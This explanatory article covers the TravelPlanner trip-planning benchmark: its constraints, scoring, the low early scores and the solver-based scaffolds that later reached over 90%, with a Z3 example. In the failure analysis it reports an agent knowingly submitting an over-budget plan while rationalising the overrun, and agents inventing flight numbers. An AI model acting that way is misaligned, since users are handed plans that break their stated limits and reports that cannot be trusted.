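# TravelPlanner: how scores rose from 0.6% to near 100% as solvers, checkers and search were added

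## What TravelPlanner asks for and how it scores a plan

TravelPlanner is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scorer, for systems that plan trips with a large language model. Each task is a short written request for a trip within the United States. The system must answer with a day-by-day itinerary that covers transport, three meals a day, sights and a place to sleep. Researchers at Fudan University, Ohio State University, Pennsylvania State University and Meta released the benchmark in February 2024. Their scorer checks each itinerary against nine to twelve constraints, depending on the request, and a plan that breaks any of them fails. In the full version of the test, the best agent they tried, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, passed 0.6% of the tasks. Within a year, systems that used models of the same era passed more than 90%.

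A language model on its own only continues text. The scaffold is everything developers add around the model to make a working system, including prompts, search tools, solvers, programs that check drafts, and loops that prompt the model again. The same model can score differently in different scaffolds because the scaffold determines what the model sees before it writes, how many attempts it gets, and what happens to its drafts. A bare scaffold submits the first draft unchanged, while a more elaborate one can test the draft, return it to the model for repair, or use another program to search for a valid combination.

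### The requests

The benchmark has 1,225 requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built each request in *TravelPlanner* by drawing a departure city, a destination and a range of dates at random, then choosing a trip length and difficulty level. A 3-day trip visits one named city. A 5-day trip visits two cities and a 7-day trip visits three. For these longer trips, the request names only a state, so the planner must also choose cities that flights or roads connect.

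A request's difficulty level depends on how many hard constraints it has, meaning requirements it states outright. Easy requests come from a single traveller with a budget. Medium requests come from groups of two to eight people and add one demand about cuisine, room type or house rules. Hard requests add three demands, drawn from the same list plus a ban on flying or on driving oneself. GPT-4 turned each of these records into ordinary English.

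In one hard request, a party of five plans to leave Indianapolis for a week in March 2022 and visit three cities in Colorado on a budget of $15,100. They are bringing pets and want entire rooms and Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

The requests fall into nine groups, based on three trip lengths and three difficulty levels. The training set has 5 requests from each group (45 in all), with worked plans that developers may study, and the validation set has 20 from each (180 in all). The remaining 1,000 requests form the test set, where group sizes range from 82 (hard 3-day trips) to 122 (easy 3-day trips). Each request is worth 0.56 percentage points on the validation set and 0.1 on the test set, so small differences between validation scores mean little.

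### A closed world of flights and rooms

A plan may use only facts from a fixed database, which Xie and colleagues call the sandbox. Agents search it with six tools. Of its nearly four million entries, 3,827,361 are flights, from 1 March to 1 April 2022. The rest are 17,603 driving distances, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and a list of 312 cities.

Much of this world is invented on purpose. The flights come from public records, but each price is the distance multiplied by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. Xie and colleagues took restaurants from a Zomato listing and rooms from Airbnb data, then assigned cities, cuisines and house rules at random. As a result, a refurbished room in Bushwick, a district of Brooklyn, is listed in Charlotte, North Carolina. On the benchmark's project page, Ohio State University's language-processing group (OSU NLP Group) explains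 that a model may have seen the original data in training, and that the changes keep it from answering from memory.

Twenty graduate students then wrote a plan for every request. Each plan took them about twelve minutes and earned them 80 cents on average. Xie and colleagues accepted a plan only if it passed the script that scores machine-written plans, so each request has at least one solution. In the accepted plan for the Colorado party, the travelers drive 2,132 km to Grand Junction, continue to Alamosa and Denver, and spend two nights in each city. The plan lists seventeen different restaurants. The first day's drive takes 19 hours and 21 minutes, which the rules allow.

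Xie and colleagues also used the student plans to tighten the budgets. The first budgets came from rules of thumb, and they worried that some were generous enough to make the task easy. They replaced them with figures based on what the accepted plans cost. Each budget is therefore close to the price of one known solution, which may not be the cheapest.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) puts human accuracy on the benchmark at 100%. The figure is that high because Xie and colleagues kept only plans that passed when they built the set. It does not measure how often people pass on a single attempt, without a script to check for what they missed.

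### Thirteen constraints

The scorer checks a plan against the conditions in this table that apply to the request. Of the thirteen, nine apply to an easy request, ten to a medium one and twelve to a hard one. The scorer does not compare the plan with the student's, because a request can have many valid answers.

| Kind | Constraint | What the plan has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within Sandbox | Every flight, restaurant, attraction and room exists in the database |
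| Commonsense | Complete Information | No key item is missing, such as a room for a night away |
| Commonsense | Within Current City | Each day's activities lie in that day's city or cities |
| Commonsense | Reasonable City Route | The changes of city make sense |
| Commonsense | Diverse Restaurants | No restaurant appears twice |
| Commonsense | Diverse Attractions | No attraction appears twice |
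| Commonsense | Non-conflicting Transportation | The means of transport fit together; a flight and one's own car in the same trip conflict |
| Commonsense | Minimum Nights Stay | Each stay lasts at least as many nights as the room's listing demands |
| Hard | Budget | The total cost stays within the stated sum |
| Hard | Room Rule | The house rules permit what the party needs: parties, smoking, children under 10, pets or visitors |
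| Hard | Room Type | The rooms are of the requested type: entire, private, shared, or anything except shared |
| Hard | Cuisine | The meals include every cuisine requested |
| Hard | Transportation | The plan avoids flying, or avoids self-driving, where the request rules it out |

The eight commonsense constraints apply to every request, but they aren't mentioned in the requests or listed in the standard prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to take all information from the data provided, which covers Within Sandbox, and a general remark that details should "align with commonsense". The prompts for two of the four strategies that Xie and colleagues tried add that meals and attractions should vary. Minimum stays appear only as a field in the room listings, and the instructions don't identify them as a constraint.

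The standard prompt includes a sample itinerary to show the format, but that itinerary breaks the Diverse Restaurants rule. The travellers eat at Olive Tree Cafe in Charlotte for breakfast on the second day and lunch on the third, so the scorer would fail the plan.

Some of the eight rules are more necessary than others. A traveller can't take a flight that doesn't exist, but the rule against repeating a restaurant is a preference that many travellers don't share. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the criteria reflect their own consensus. When comparing scores, it matters a lot whether a system's developer put the eight rules in its prompt or code, because a planner that has to guess them faces a harder task.

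Xie and colleagues also describe two environment constraints. Some pairs of cities have no flight or road between them in the data, and some cities have no listed attractions. Neither constraint is scored separately. An agent facing such a gap tends to invent an entry, so the plan fails Within Sandbox, or leave a blank, so it fails Complete Information.

The scoring script checks the hard constraints by lookup and arithmetic. For the budget, it adds up the cost of transport, meals and rooms. Fares and meals count once per person, a party needs one car for every five people, and the number of rooms depends on how many guests each one holds. Attractions are counted as free. A cuisine requirement is met if at least one restaurant on the trip, outside the departure city, offers that cuisine.

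### From a plan to a score

Agents usually write their plans as prose or as a loosely formatted list. In the original set-up, another model, GPT-4-Turbo, copies the transport, meals, sights and rooms into a fixed structure. The scripts then check that structure and produce four kinds of score.

The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent submits any plan. An agent that searches for its own data has up to 30 steps, and the run stops early if the agent makes three failed attempts in a row or takes the same action three times in a row.

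The micro pass rate looks at single constraints. Let *P* be the set of plans and *C*ₚ the constraints of one kind, commonsense or hard, that apply to plan *p*. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 where it does not:

$$\text{Micro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate looks at whole plans and gives credit only to those that meet all the constraints of that kind:

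$$\text{Macro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

If ten plans each break exactly one of the eight commonsense rules, they meet 70 of 80 constraints. Their micro pass rate is 87.5%, but their macro pass rate is zero.

The headline score is the final pass rate, the share of all tasks for which the plan meets every commonsense and every hard constraint. For an easy request, a plan must meet the eight commonsense rules and the budget, which makes nine constraints. A planner that met each one independently with a probability of 90% would pass about 39% of such requests, and at 99% it would pass about 91%. For a hard request with twelve constraints, the same probabilities give 28% and 89%. These figures are only a rough guide because real constraints are not independent (the cheapest room may also have the longest minimum stay, for example),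 but they show how a modest gain in reliability on each constraint can greatly raise the final pass rate.

The scoring also links the two kinds of constraint. If a plan fails Within Sandbox or Complete Information, the OSU NLP Group leaves it out of the hard-constraint calculation, because an invented hotel has no price or house rules to look up. *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version, in which a plan has to meet all eight commonsense constraints before it gets any feedback on the hard ones. Under either rule, a hard-constraint score partly reflects how well the planner did on common sense, so it is a poor measure of budgeting skill alone.

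Researchers get official pass rates for the validation and test sets by uploading their plans to an online leaderboard. Chen and colleagues scored both sets this way, but they fed the benchmark's evaluation results back to a model only on the validation set, because they could not get that feedback offline for the test tasks. Any system that consults the scoring rules while it plans has the same problem, which is one reason many published results cover only the 180 validation tasks.

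### Two ways to sit the test

In two-stage mode, the agent starts with only the request and the search tools. It looks up cities, flights, roads, rooms, restaurants and sights, and saves selected results in a notebook. The planning step receives only the request and the notebook. If the agent didn't look up the flight home, or found it but didn't save it, the planner can't use it. A failed plan in this mode may therefore come from bad searching, bad planning or both.

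In sole-planning mode, the model doesn't have to search, because the prompt already contains the relevant flights, driving distances, rooms, restaurants and attractions. It only has to choose among them. Chen and colleagues count an average of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in this material. The simplest scaffold for this mode is direct prompting, in which the developer asks the model once for a plan, without a loop, checker or solver.

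The second mode, sole-planning, removes a decision as well as the need to gather information. Xie and colleagues filled the prompts with data for the cities in the students' plans, so on 5-day and 7-day trips the model doesn't have to work out which two or three cities in a state fit together. The students had already found a combination that works within the budget. A model's sole-planning and two-stage scores therefore come from different tasks, and the sole-planning score is normally higher.

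### A draft that fails

An example from the appendix of Gundawar and colleagues' paper shows how TravelPlanner scores a single plan. They tested LLM-Modulo, a scaffold in which programs check a model's drafts, in sole-planning mode on the validation set. The request, one of the simplest in TravelPlanner, is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, from 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of $1,400. It includes no requirements for food, rooms or transport, so only the budget and the eight commonsense rules apply.

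GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the draft. On the first day, the traveller takes flight F3792603 at 09:19 and lands at 10:59. The plan includes no breakfast, which the format marks with a dash. The traveller then visits the SkyWheel and WonderWorks, has lunch at Exotic India and dinner at Twigly, and stays the night at "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", another New York listing that was randomly placed on the coast.

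Most of that day's plan is valid on its own. The flight connects the right two cities, every activity is in Myrtle Beach, and the two restaurants are different, as are the two attractions. Flying in also means the traveller can't use their own car on the trip, because driving home would conflict with the flight out. Gundawar and colleagues checked drafts like this one with the benchmark's own scoring code, which found two faults here.

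The first fault is that the plan does not meet the Brooklyn room's minimum stay. A 3-day trip has only two nights, so a room that requires three can never be part of a valid answer. To avoid this error, a planner has to compare the minimum-nights field with the length of the whole stay before it chooses a room for the first night. The second fault is the breakfast on day 3, which the code reports as invalid or absent from the data, an error that falls under Within Sandbox. A listed Myrtle Beach restaurant that the plan had not already used would have fixed this.

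The code reported nothing about the $1,400, but this is weak evidence that the draft was affordable, because the official scorer doesn't check the hard constraints once a plan fails Within Sandbox.

If the two faults break two separate rules, the draft meets six of the eight commonsense constraints, a micro pass rate of 75%. Its macro pass rate is zero. A traveller could fix the plan in a minute by changing one room and one breakfast, but it adds no more to the final pass rate, the headline score, than a blank page would.

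## February 2024: GPT-4 agents pass 0.6% of tasks

Xie and colleagues ran the first TravelPlanner experiments with five language models. Three were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro. Anyone can download the other two, Mistral-7B-32K and Mixtral-8x7B, which came from the French company Mistral AI.

In two-stage mode, all five models used a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action such as a flight search, and reads the result. The agent had up to 30 steps to collect data, then wrote the plan in one go.

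In sole-planning mode, with the data already in the prompt, Xie and colleagues compared direct prompting with three other strategies. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the model writes out its reasoning first. ReAct here gives the model a calculator that returns the cost of one day's plan at a time. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong in a failed attempt and read that before trying again. To save money, they ran these three on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with one extra run of Reflexion on GPT-4-Turbo, and left out methods that explore a tree of partial answers, such as Tree of Thoughts.

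### The scores

The table gives the results in percent. All columns except the last are for the 1,000 test tasks.

| Set-up | Plans delivered | Commonsense, micro / macro | Hard, micro / macro | Final pass rate, test | Final pass rate, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (no language model) | 100 | 72.0 / 0 | 52.4 / 31.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Two-stage mode** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-32K | 7.0 | 4.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
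| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.2 | 32.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.1 | 24.9 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91.8 | 57.9 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.1 | 63.3 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Sole-planning mode** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct | 100 | 59.5 / 2.7 | 9.5 / 4.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain-of-thought | 100 | 64.4 / 2.3 | 9.8 / 3.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
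| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAct | 81.6 | 45.9 / 2.5 | 10.7 / 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Reflexion | 92.1 | 52.1 / 2.2 | 9.9 / 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, direct | 99.3 | 67.0 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro, direct | 93.7 | 64.7 / 7.9 | 10.6 / 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct | 100 | 80.6 / 15.2 | 44.3 / 23.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The 0.6% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4-Turbo's score in two-stage mode. When given the data, the same model passed 4.4% of the test tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, also reached 0.6% when it didn't have to search. The paper's statement that all models other than GPT-4 failed every task is true only in two-stage mode, since Gemini Pro passed 21 test tasks when it had the data.

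Prompting strategy made no measurable difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the four strategies, six, four, seven and six of its 1,000 plans passed.

Greedy search is a short program that always picks the cheapest transport, restaurant and room, and chooses attractions at random. It met every hard constraint on 31.8% of the test tasks, more than GPT-4-Turbo did with the data supplied. None of its plans met all eight commonsense rules, probably because it sends the traveller back to the cheapest restaurant in a city for the next meal. The result is weak evidence about search in general, because the program ignores most of the rules. In April 2024, other researchers got very different results by pairing GPT-4 with a constraint solver.

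### One pass in 180

GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6% stands for one plan out of 180 on the validation set and six out of 1,000 on the test set. Such small counts leave the true pass rate uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval contains every true rate *p* under which a count at least as high, and a count at least as low, as the actual one would each have a probability of 2.5% or more. For one pass in 180, the upper end of the interval is the solution of

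$$(1-p)^{180} + 180\,p\,(1-p)^{179} = 0.025$$

which is 3.1%. The lower end is 0.01%, so the validation result is compatible with a pass rate of one in thirty and with one in several thousand. For six passes in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.3%.

A model with a true pass rate of 0.6% would fail all 180 validation tasks about one time in three. The validation set is therefore too small to show that GPT-4-Turbo, which passed one task, is better than the other four agents, which passed none. Supplying the data has a much clearer effect. With it, GPT-4-Turbo passed 44 of the 1,000 test tasks. The confidence interval for that rate is 3.2% to 5.9%, well above the interval for two-stage mode.

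These intervals account only for chance in which tasks are in the set. A language model can also write a different plan when given the same prompt again. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, repeated the direct GPT-4-Turbo run on the validation set and again got a final score of 4.4%, or eight plans. But 25.6% of the plans met all eight commonsense rules, compared with 17.2% in Xie and colleagues' run, a difference of about fifteen plans.

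### Most constraints met, most plans failed

With the data supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the single commonsense constraints on the test set, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Xie and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that agents "fail to consider multiple constraints holistically". Simple multiplication already produces a gap of about that size. If a planner met each of eight rules with a probability of 80.6%, and a failure on one had no bearing on the others, the share of plans that met all eight would be

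$$0.806^8 \approx 0.178$$

or about 18%.

That estimate is a little too high because it uses the same pass rate for every rule. For a fixed average, the product of eight rates is largest when they are all equal, but GPT-4-Turbo's ranged from about 30% to 100%. Multiplying the actual rates within each difficulty level, and weighting the levels by their size, gives about 12%. The observed 15.2% is higher, so failures were slightly concentrated in the same plans. These figures can be explained without a special weakness in handling constraints jointly, since a planner that failed each rule independently would have scored about as badly.

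On the test set, 15.2% of the plans met all the commonsense constraints, 23.1% met all the hard constraints, and 4.4% met both sets. If the two results were independent, 3.5% would have met both. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which links the two kinds of constraint.

In *TREK* (2026), a newer and separate travel benchmark, a much stronger model also passed all the checks together less often than it passed any one of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks, wrote physically feasible plans on 86.3%, and met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs on only 50.7%. Its plans had no faults on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks.

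### Which constraints the plans broke

Xie and colleagues broke down GPT-4-Turbo's test results by constraint and difficulty. The table combines their figures into one percentage pass rate per constraint, weighted by the number of easy, medium and hard requests. Room Rule, Cuisine and Room Type apply only to some medium and hard requests, so their cells show the range between the pass rates at those two levels. Transportation applies only to some hard requests.

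| Constraint | Two-stage mode | Sole-planning mode, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox | 34 | 76 |
| Complete Information | 55 | 96 |
| Within Current City | 68 | 84 |
| Reasonable City Route | 48 | 99 |
| Diverse Restaurants | 84 | 90 |
| Diverse Attractions | 93 | 100 |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | 75 | 68 |
| Minimum Nights Stay | 48 | 32 |
| Budget | 8 | 33 |
| Room Rule | 6 to 11 | 32 to 44 |
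| Cuisine | 11 | 47 to 58 |
| Room Type | 12 to 14 | 46 to 57 |
| Transportation | 19 | 78 |
| All constraints (final pass rate) | 0.6 | 4.4 |

With the data supplied, GPT-4-Turbo broke the minimum-stay rule more often than any other commonsense rule. It met the rule on about 32% of tasks across the three levels, which capped its final pass rate at about 32%. If it had always met this rule and its other rates had stayed the same, multiplying the rates gives an estimate that about 37% of its plans would have met every commonsense rule, instead of 12%.

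Xie and colleagues treat the minimum stay and the budget as global constraints, which a planner can satisfy only by considering the whole trip. They attribute failures on these constraints to language models producing text one piece at a time, which keeps a model from following several possible continuations and comparing where they lead. A simpler explanation for the minimum-stay failures is that the instructions never identify the minimum stay as a rule, so the model may have had no reason to check it.

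The budget is better evidence for their view because every request states it. GPT-4-Turbo kept to it on 37.4% of easy requests and 25.1% of hard ones. In one of their examples, a Reflexion agent noticed that it had overspent but failed to correct it. The agent was planning three days in San Diego for a traveller from Detroit with $3,000. It priced the days at $1,412, $721 and $1,114, a total of $3,247. It then picked a cheaper lunch and a cheaper breakfast for the last day, which brought the total down to $3,216. It treated the flights and the room as fixed, and changing the room would have meant revising a decision from the first day. The agent reasoned that a small overrun might be acceptable because the traveller could find deals on the spot, and submitted the plan.

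In the extra run of Reflexion on GPT-4-Turbo, the model could look up costs, and 40.0% of its validation plans met all the hard constraints, up from 22.2% with direct prompting. But only 6.1% met all the commonsense rules, down from 17.2%, and the agent delivered a plan on 80.6% of tasks. The final pass rate was 3.3%, or six plans, compared with eight for direct prompting. The cost lookups probably helped with the budget, but they gave the agent no information about minimum stays or repeated restaurants.

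Some plans contained invented entries even though the real ones were in the prompt. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo gave the outbound and return flights the same flight number. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of details in a long prompt.

The TravelPlanner paper also concludes that performance falls as the number of hard constraints grows. In two-stage mode, GPT-4-Turbo passed four easy tasks, one medium and one hard, too few to show a trend. In sole-planning mode, it passed 28 easy tasks, nine medium and seven hard (8.0%, 2.7% and 2.2% of the tasks at each level). The drop from easy to medium is clear, but medium requests also come from groups instead of single travellers, so the added constraint may not be the only cause. There is no reliable difference between medium and hard requests.

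### Searches that came back empty

In two-stage mode, GPT-4-Turbo delivered no plan on 69 of the 1,000 test tasks. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of its tool-use errors, and repeating the same action in a loop made up 6.0%. The other models also called the tools with wrong arguments. Gemini Pro's delivery rate was low for a more sensible reason: it tended to refuse to write a plan when it had found too little information. The benchmark counts both such a refusal and an invented itinerary as failures.

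Agents often hit dead ends because they searched for flights in a year that the sandbox doesn't cover. One agent planning a trip from Syracuse to two cities in Georgia looked for flights in March 2023, although the request gave the year as 2022, and found none. It decided that it had run out of options, wrongly believed that the instructions stopped it from looking up a drive, and wrote a plan with a made-up flight, F1234567.

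Most failures came later, though. GPT-4-Turbo delivered 925 plans that broke at least one constraint, and many of them lacked data the agent had never saved. A 7-day trip through three cities has four legs, including the trips there and back. For such trips, the notebook held an average of 0.8 flight entries and 1.2 driving entries, so on average at least half the legs had no flight or driving data. The agent did better with the three cities themselves, saving an average of 2.5 entries for rooms and 2.4 each for restaurants and attractions.

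These gaps account for much of the difference between the modes. Pass rates for Within Sandbox and Complete Information, the two rules that missing data affects most directly, were far lower in two-stage mode. One plan for a 3-day trip from Oakland to Tucson ended in Tucson without returning to Oakland. Xie and colleagues compare the drop in scores to the way a person's "cognitive capacity" suffers when multitasking. Missing data and the added task of choosing cities could cause the same drop even if the agents had no such limit on multitasking.

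Two rules are exceptions to the pattern. In two-stage mode, GPT-4-Turbo did better on minimum stays, at 46% to 51%, and had fewer transport conflicts on easy and medium requests. Xie and colleagues don't explain this. The script may find no violation when a plan has no valid room or flight, in which case the higher rates don't reflect better planning.

### The verdict of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues concluded that current language agents "are not yet capable of handling such complex planning tasks". They called for more sophisticated planning strategies, naming backtracking and heuristic methods. A planner that backtracks returns to an earlier choice when it gets stuck and changes it, as the San Diego agent could have done with its room. A heuristic planner estimates where each choice is likely to lead and follows the promising ones. Both techniques are standard in older planning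 programs, but the scaffolds in the experiments used neither.

The TravelPlanner paper also called it "non-trivial progress" that a language agent could attempt such a task, and reported that an agent took one or two minutes to make a plan that took a person twelve. The researchers encouraged developers to use feedback from the scoring scripts on the training set, for example in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They prohibited "any form of cheating" on the validation and test sets, but did not say whether a system may run the same checks on its own drafts.

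### How others cited the result in 2024

Xie and colleagues kept the 0.6% in the abstract when they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. *Can GPT-4 plan your next vacation?*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, repeated that figure without the 4.4%. It reported that GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 0.6% of tasks and that the other models could not complete a single one, and took this as clear evidence that current models alone fall short of human-level planning. A later Decoder article on the benchmark called the results disappointing for every model, including the 15.6% reached by o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers.

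The best-known use of the result among researchers came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Position* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but can supply ideas to a system with reliable external checks. They cited a "startlingly low" 0.7% on TravelPlanner as the best result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which it reached using ReAct with the data supplied. GPT-4-Turbo, also given the data, had reached 4.4%. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, from the same group, wrote in their introduction that models achieve less than 1% where humans score 100%, although they also reported the 4.4%. Both papers used the low scores as a baseline for the group's own system.

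Kambhampati and colleagues base their wider argument on stronger evidence than TravelPlanner. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems without a worked example. It solved none when they gave the same actions and objects misleading names. Renaming does not change the puzzle's logic and would not have affected a conventional planning program, so they inferred that models mostly recall plans that resemble the problem. TravelPlanner has no comparable control. A failed itinerary may reflect poor planning, a missed search or a rule that the model never saw.

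Models of the same generation scored higher on another 2024 benchmark, *NATURAL PLAN*, which put all the necessary information in the prompt, along with five worked examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trip-planning tasks and GPT-4 solved 31.1%. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o solved only 3.7%, because it struggled with flight connections and travel dates.

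## April 2024: the model writes the constraints and a solver finds the plan

Constraint solvers can go back on an earlier choice when it leads nowhere, an ability Xie and colleagues found missing from language agents. But solvers can't read a request written in English. In April 2024, two months after TravelPlanner's release, *Large Language Models Can Plan Your Travels Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined a solver with GPT-4. GPT-4 turned each request into a Python program that stated the constraints, and the solver searched for a plan that met them. The system passed 97.0% of the 1,000 test tasks.

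A year later the researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, published a revised paper, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It leads with a simpler version of the system, with which GPT-4 passed 90.2% of the test tasks, and moves the 97.0% result to an appendix. The simpler version scores lower because it leaves out one translation step.

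### Constraint satisfaction and SMT solving

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and conditions on those values. *ATLAS* (2025), a later travel planner, uses the standard notation

$$P = \langle X, D, C \rangle$$

where *X* is the set of variables, *D* gives each variable *x* its domain *D*ₓ of possible values, and *C* is the set of constraints. A solution picks one value from each domain so that every constraint in *C* holds. If no such choice exists, the problem is unsatisfiable. For a trip, the variables are the choices a planner has to make, such as which flight to take on the first day. The domains come from the database, and the constraints are the benchmark's rules.

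Trying every combination would take far too long. In Hao and colleagues' encoding, a 7-day trip to three cities involves 4 journeys, 21 meals, 7 attractions and 3 places to stay. With only ten options for each of these 35 choices, there would be 10³⁵ combinations.

The most basic solvers deal with Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which every variable is either true or false and the constraints combine them with "and", "or" and "not". "The traveller flies home" fits this form, but a budget doesn't because checking it takes addition and comparison. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with what logicians call theories, including the arithmetic of whole numbers. An SMT solver treats "the total cost is at most $1,400" as a true-or-false statement and uses a specialised arithmetic procedure to handle the numbers.

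The solver guesses that one statement is true, works out what follows, and then guesses again. Meanwhile, the arithmetic procedure checks whether the numerical statements can all be true together. When they can't, the solver finds the guesses that caused the conflict, adds a constraint that forbids that combination, and goes back to change one of the guesses. One such constraint can rule out a vast number of plans. For example, once the solver has worked out that a room with a three-night minimum doesn't fit a two-night stay, it never again considers a plan with that room, whatever the meals and flights.

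Hao and colleagues stress that SMT solvers are sound and complete, meaning that any solution they return meets the constraints and that they find one whenever one exists. In practice, completeness depends on the solver having enough time and on the constraints using a kind of arithmetic it can decide. Soundness covers only the constraints in the program, so if the program leaves out a rule, the solver can return a plan that breaks it.

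### A small trip written for Z3

Hao and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research that Python programs can call. The example below uses invented prices to plan a 3-day trip to one city for one traveller with $450. A flight costs $150 each way, driving costs $40 each way, and meals cost $100 in total. Hotel 0 charges $70 a night with a three-night minimum, hotel 1 charges $110 with a two-night minimum, and hotel 2 charges $160 and accepts single nights.

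```python
from z3 import *

d0, d1, h = Ints('d0 d1 h')        # day out, day back, hotel
fly0, fly1 = Bools('fly0 fly1')    # False means own car

rate       = If(h == 0, 70, If(h == 1, 110, 160))
min_nights = If(h == 0, 3, If(h == 1, 2, 1))
nights     = d1 - d0
transport  = If(fly0, 150, 40) + If(fly1, 150, 40)

s = Solver()
s.add(d0 == 0, d1 == 2, h >= 0, h <= 2)
s.assert_and_track(fly0 == fly1, 'own car both ways or not at all')
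s.assert_and_track(min_nights <= nights, 'minimum stay')
s.assert_and_track(100 + transport + nights * rate <= 450, 'budget')

print(s.check())                   # sat
print(s.model())                   # hotel 1, own car both ways
```

The first two lines after the import create five unknowns, and the next four define quantities that depend on them. The program specifies the conditions an answer has to satisfy but not how to find one. Each `assert_and_track` line attaches a label to a constraint.

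The dates fix the stay at two nights, which rules out hotel 0 and leaves hotels 1 and 2. With hotel 1, the trip costs $400 by car or $620 by air. With hotel 2, it costs $500 or $720, so only hotel 1 by car fits the budget. A language model writing the plan from the first day onwards might have started with the cheapest hotel, and would then have had to go back and change it.

If the traveller doesn't want to drive, a constraint can require both journeys to be flights. The cheapest plan that meets the other constraints then costs $620, which is over budget, so Z3 reports that the problem is unsatisfiable. It can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of labelled constraints that cannot all hold at once. Here the ban on driving and the budget alone conflict, because even with hotel 0 the trip would cost $540, which is still over budget.

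Raising the budget to $540 wouldn't help because hotel 0 still has its three-night minimum, which would then become part of the conflict. Fixing one conflict can expose another, so repairing a request may take several rounds with the solver.

### From the request to a plan

In the simpler version of the system, the model first writes out the steps needed to encode the request. The prompt includes three requests from TravelPlanner's training set, one for each trip length, along with the steps the researchers wrote for them. One is from the party of five going from Indianapolis to Colorado. Its steps fall into nine groups, from destination cities and departure dates to accommodation and budget. They include creating variables for 21 meals, ensuring that no restaurant in a city appears twice, and excluding any place to stay whose rules contain "No pets".

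The model then translates the steps into Python, one group at a time, with sample code for each group in the prompt. Much of this work is adapting the sample code to a different trip. For example, the sample code for a 3-day trip sets the outward journey on day 0 and the return on day 2. For a 5-day trip with two cities, GPT-4 wrote code that sets the last of three journeys on day 4 and the middle one between the other two.

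The program calls search functions for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. A few lines of code load all the relevant entries at once, so the system can't fail to save a flight it needs, as the launch agents could. It also can't pick a hotel that doesn't exist, because each choice is a number that points to an entry in a list from the database.

For a longer trip, the program also has to choose the cities. It goes through the ordered combinations of cities in the state and starts a fresh solver for each. A state with 20 cities has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered combinations of three. To save time, the program first tries cities that have transport from the place of departure. Hao and colleagues limit the search to 30 minutes per request.

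If the solver finds a solution, the program prints it as an itinerary without using the model again. The constraints don't rank valid plans, so the result can look strange to a traveller, as one 5-day plan in the paper's appendix does.

The April 2024 version adds an initial stage in which the model copies the request into JSON, a plain format of named fields, with separate fields for the budget, dates, cuisines and so on. The model then writes the steps from this record instead of from the English sentence.

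### Scores, time and cost

The table gives final pass rates in percent for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large, a model from Mistral AI.

| Model | Validation | Test | Validation, with JSON step | Test, with JSON step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 98.9 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 | not run |
| Mistral-Large | 66.7 | 67.8 | 84.4 | not run |

With the JSON step, GPT-4 delivered 972 plans for the test set, and 970 of them passed. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for most tasks, but almost none of the plans were valid. When the solver-based system fails, it usually returns no plan, which is much safer for someone about to book a trip than an invalid one.

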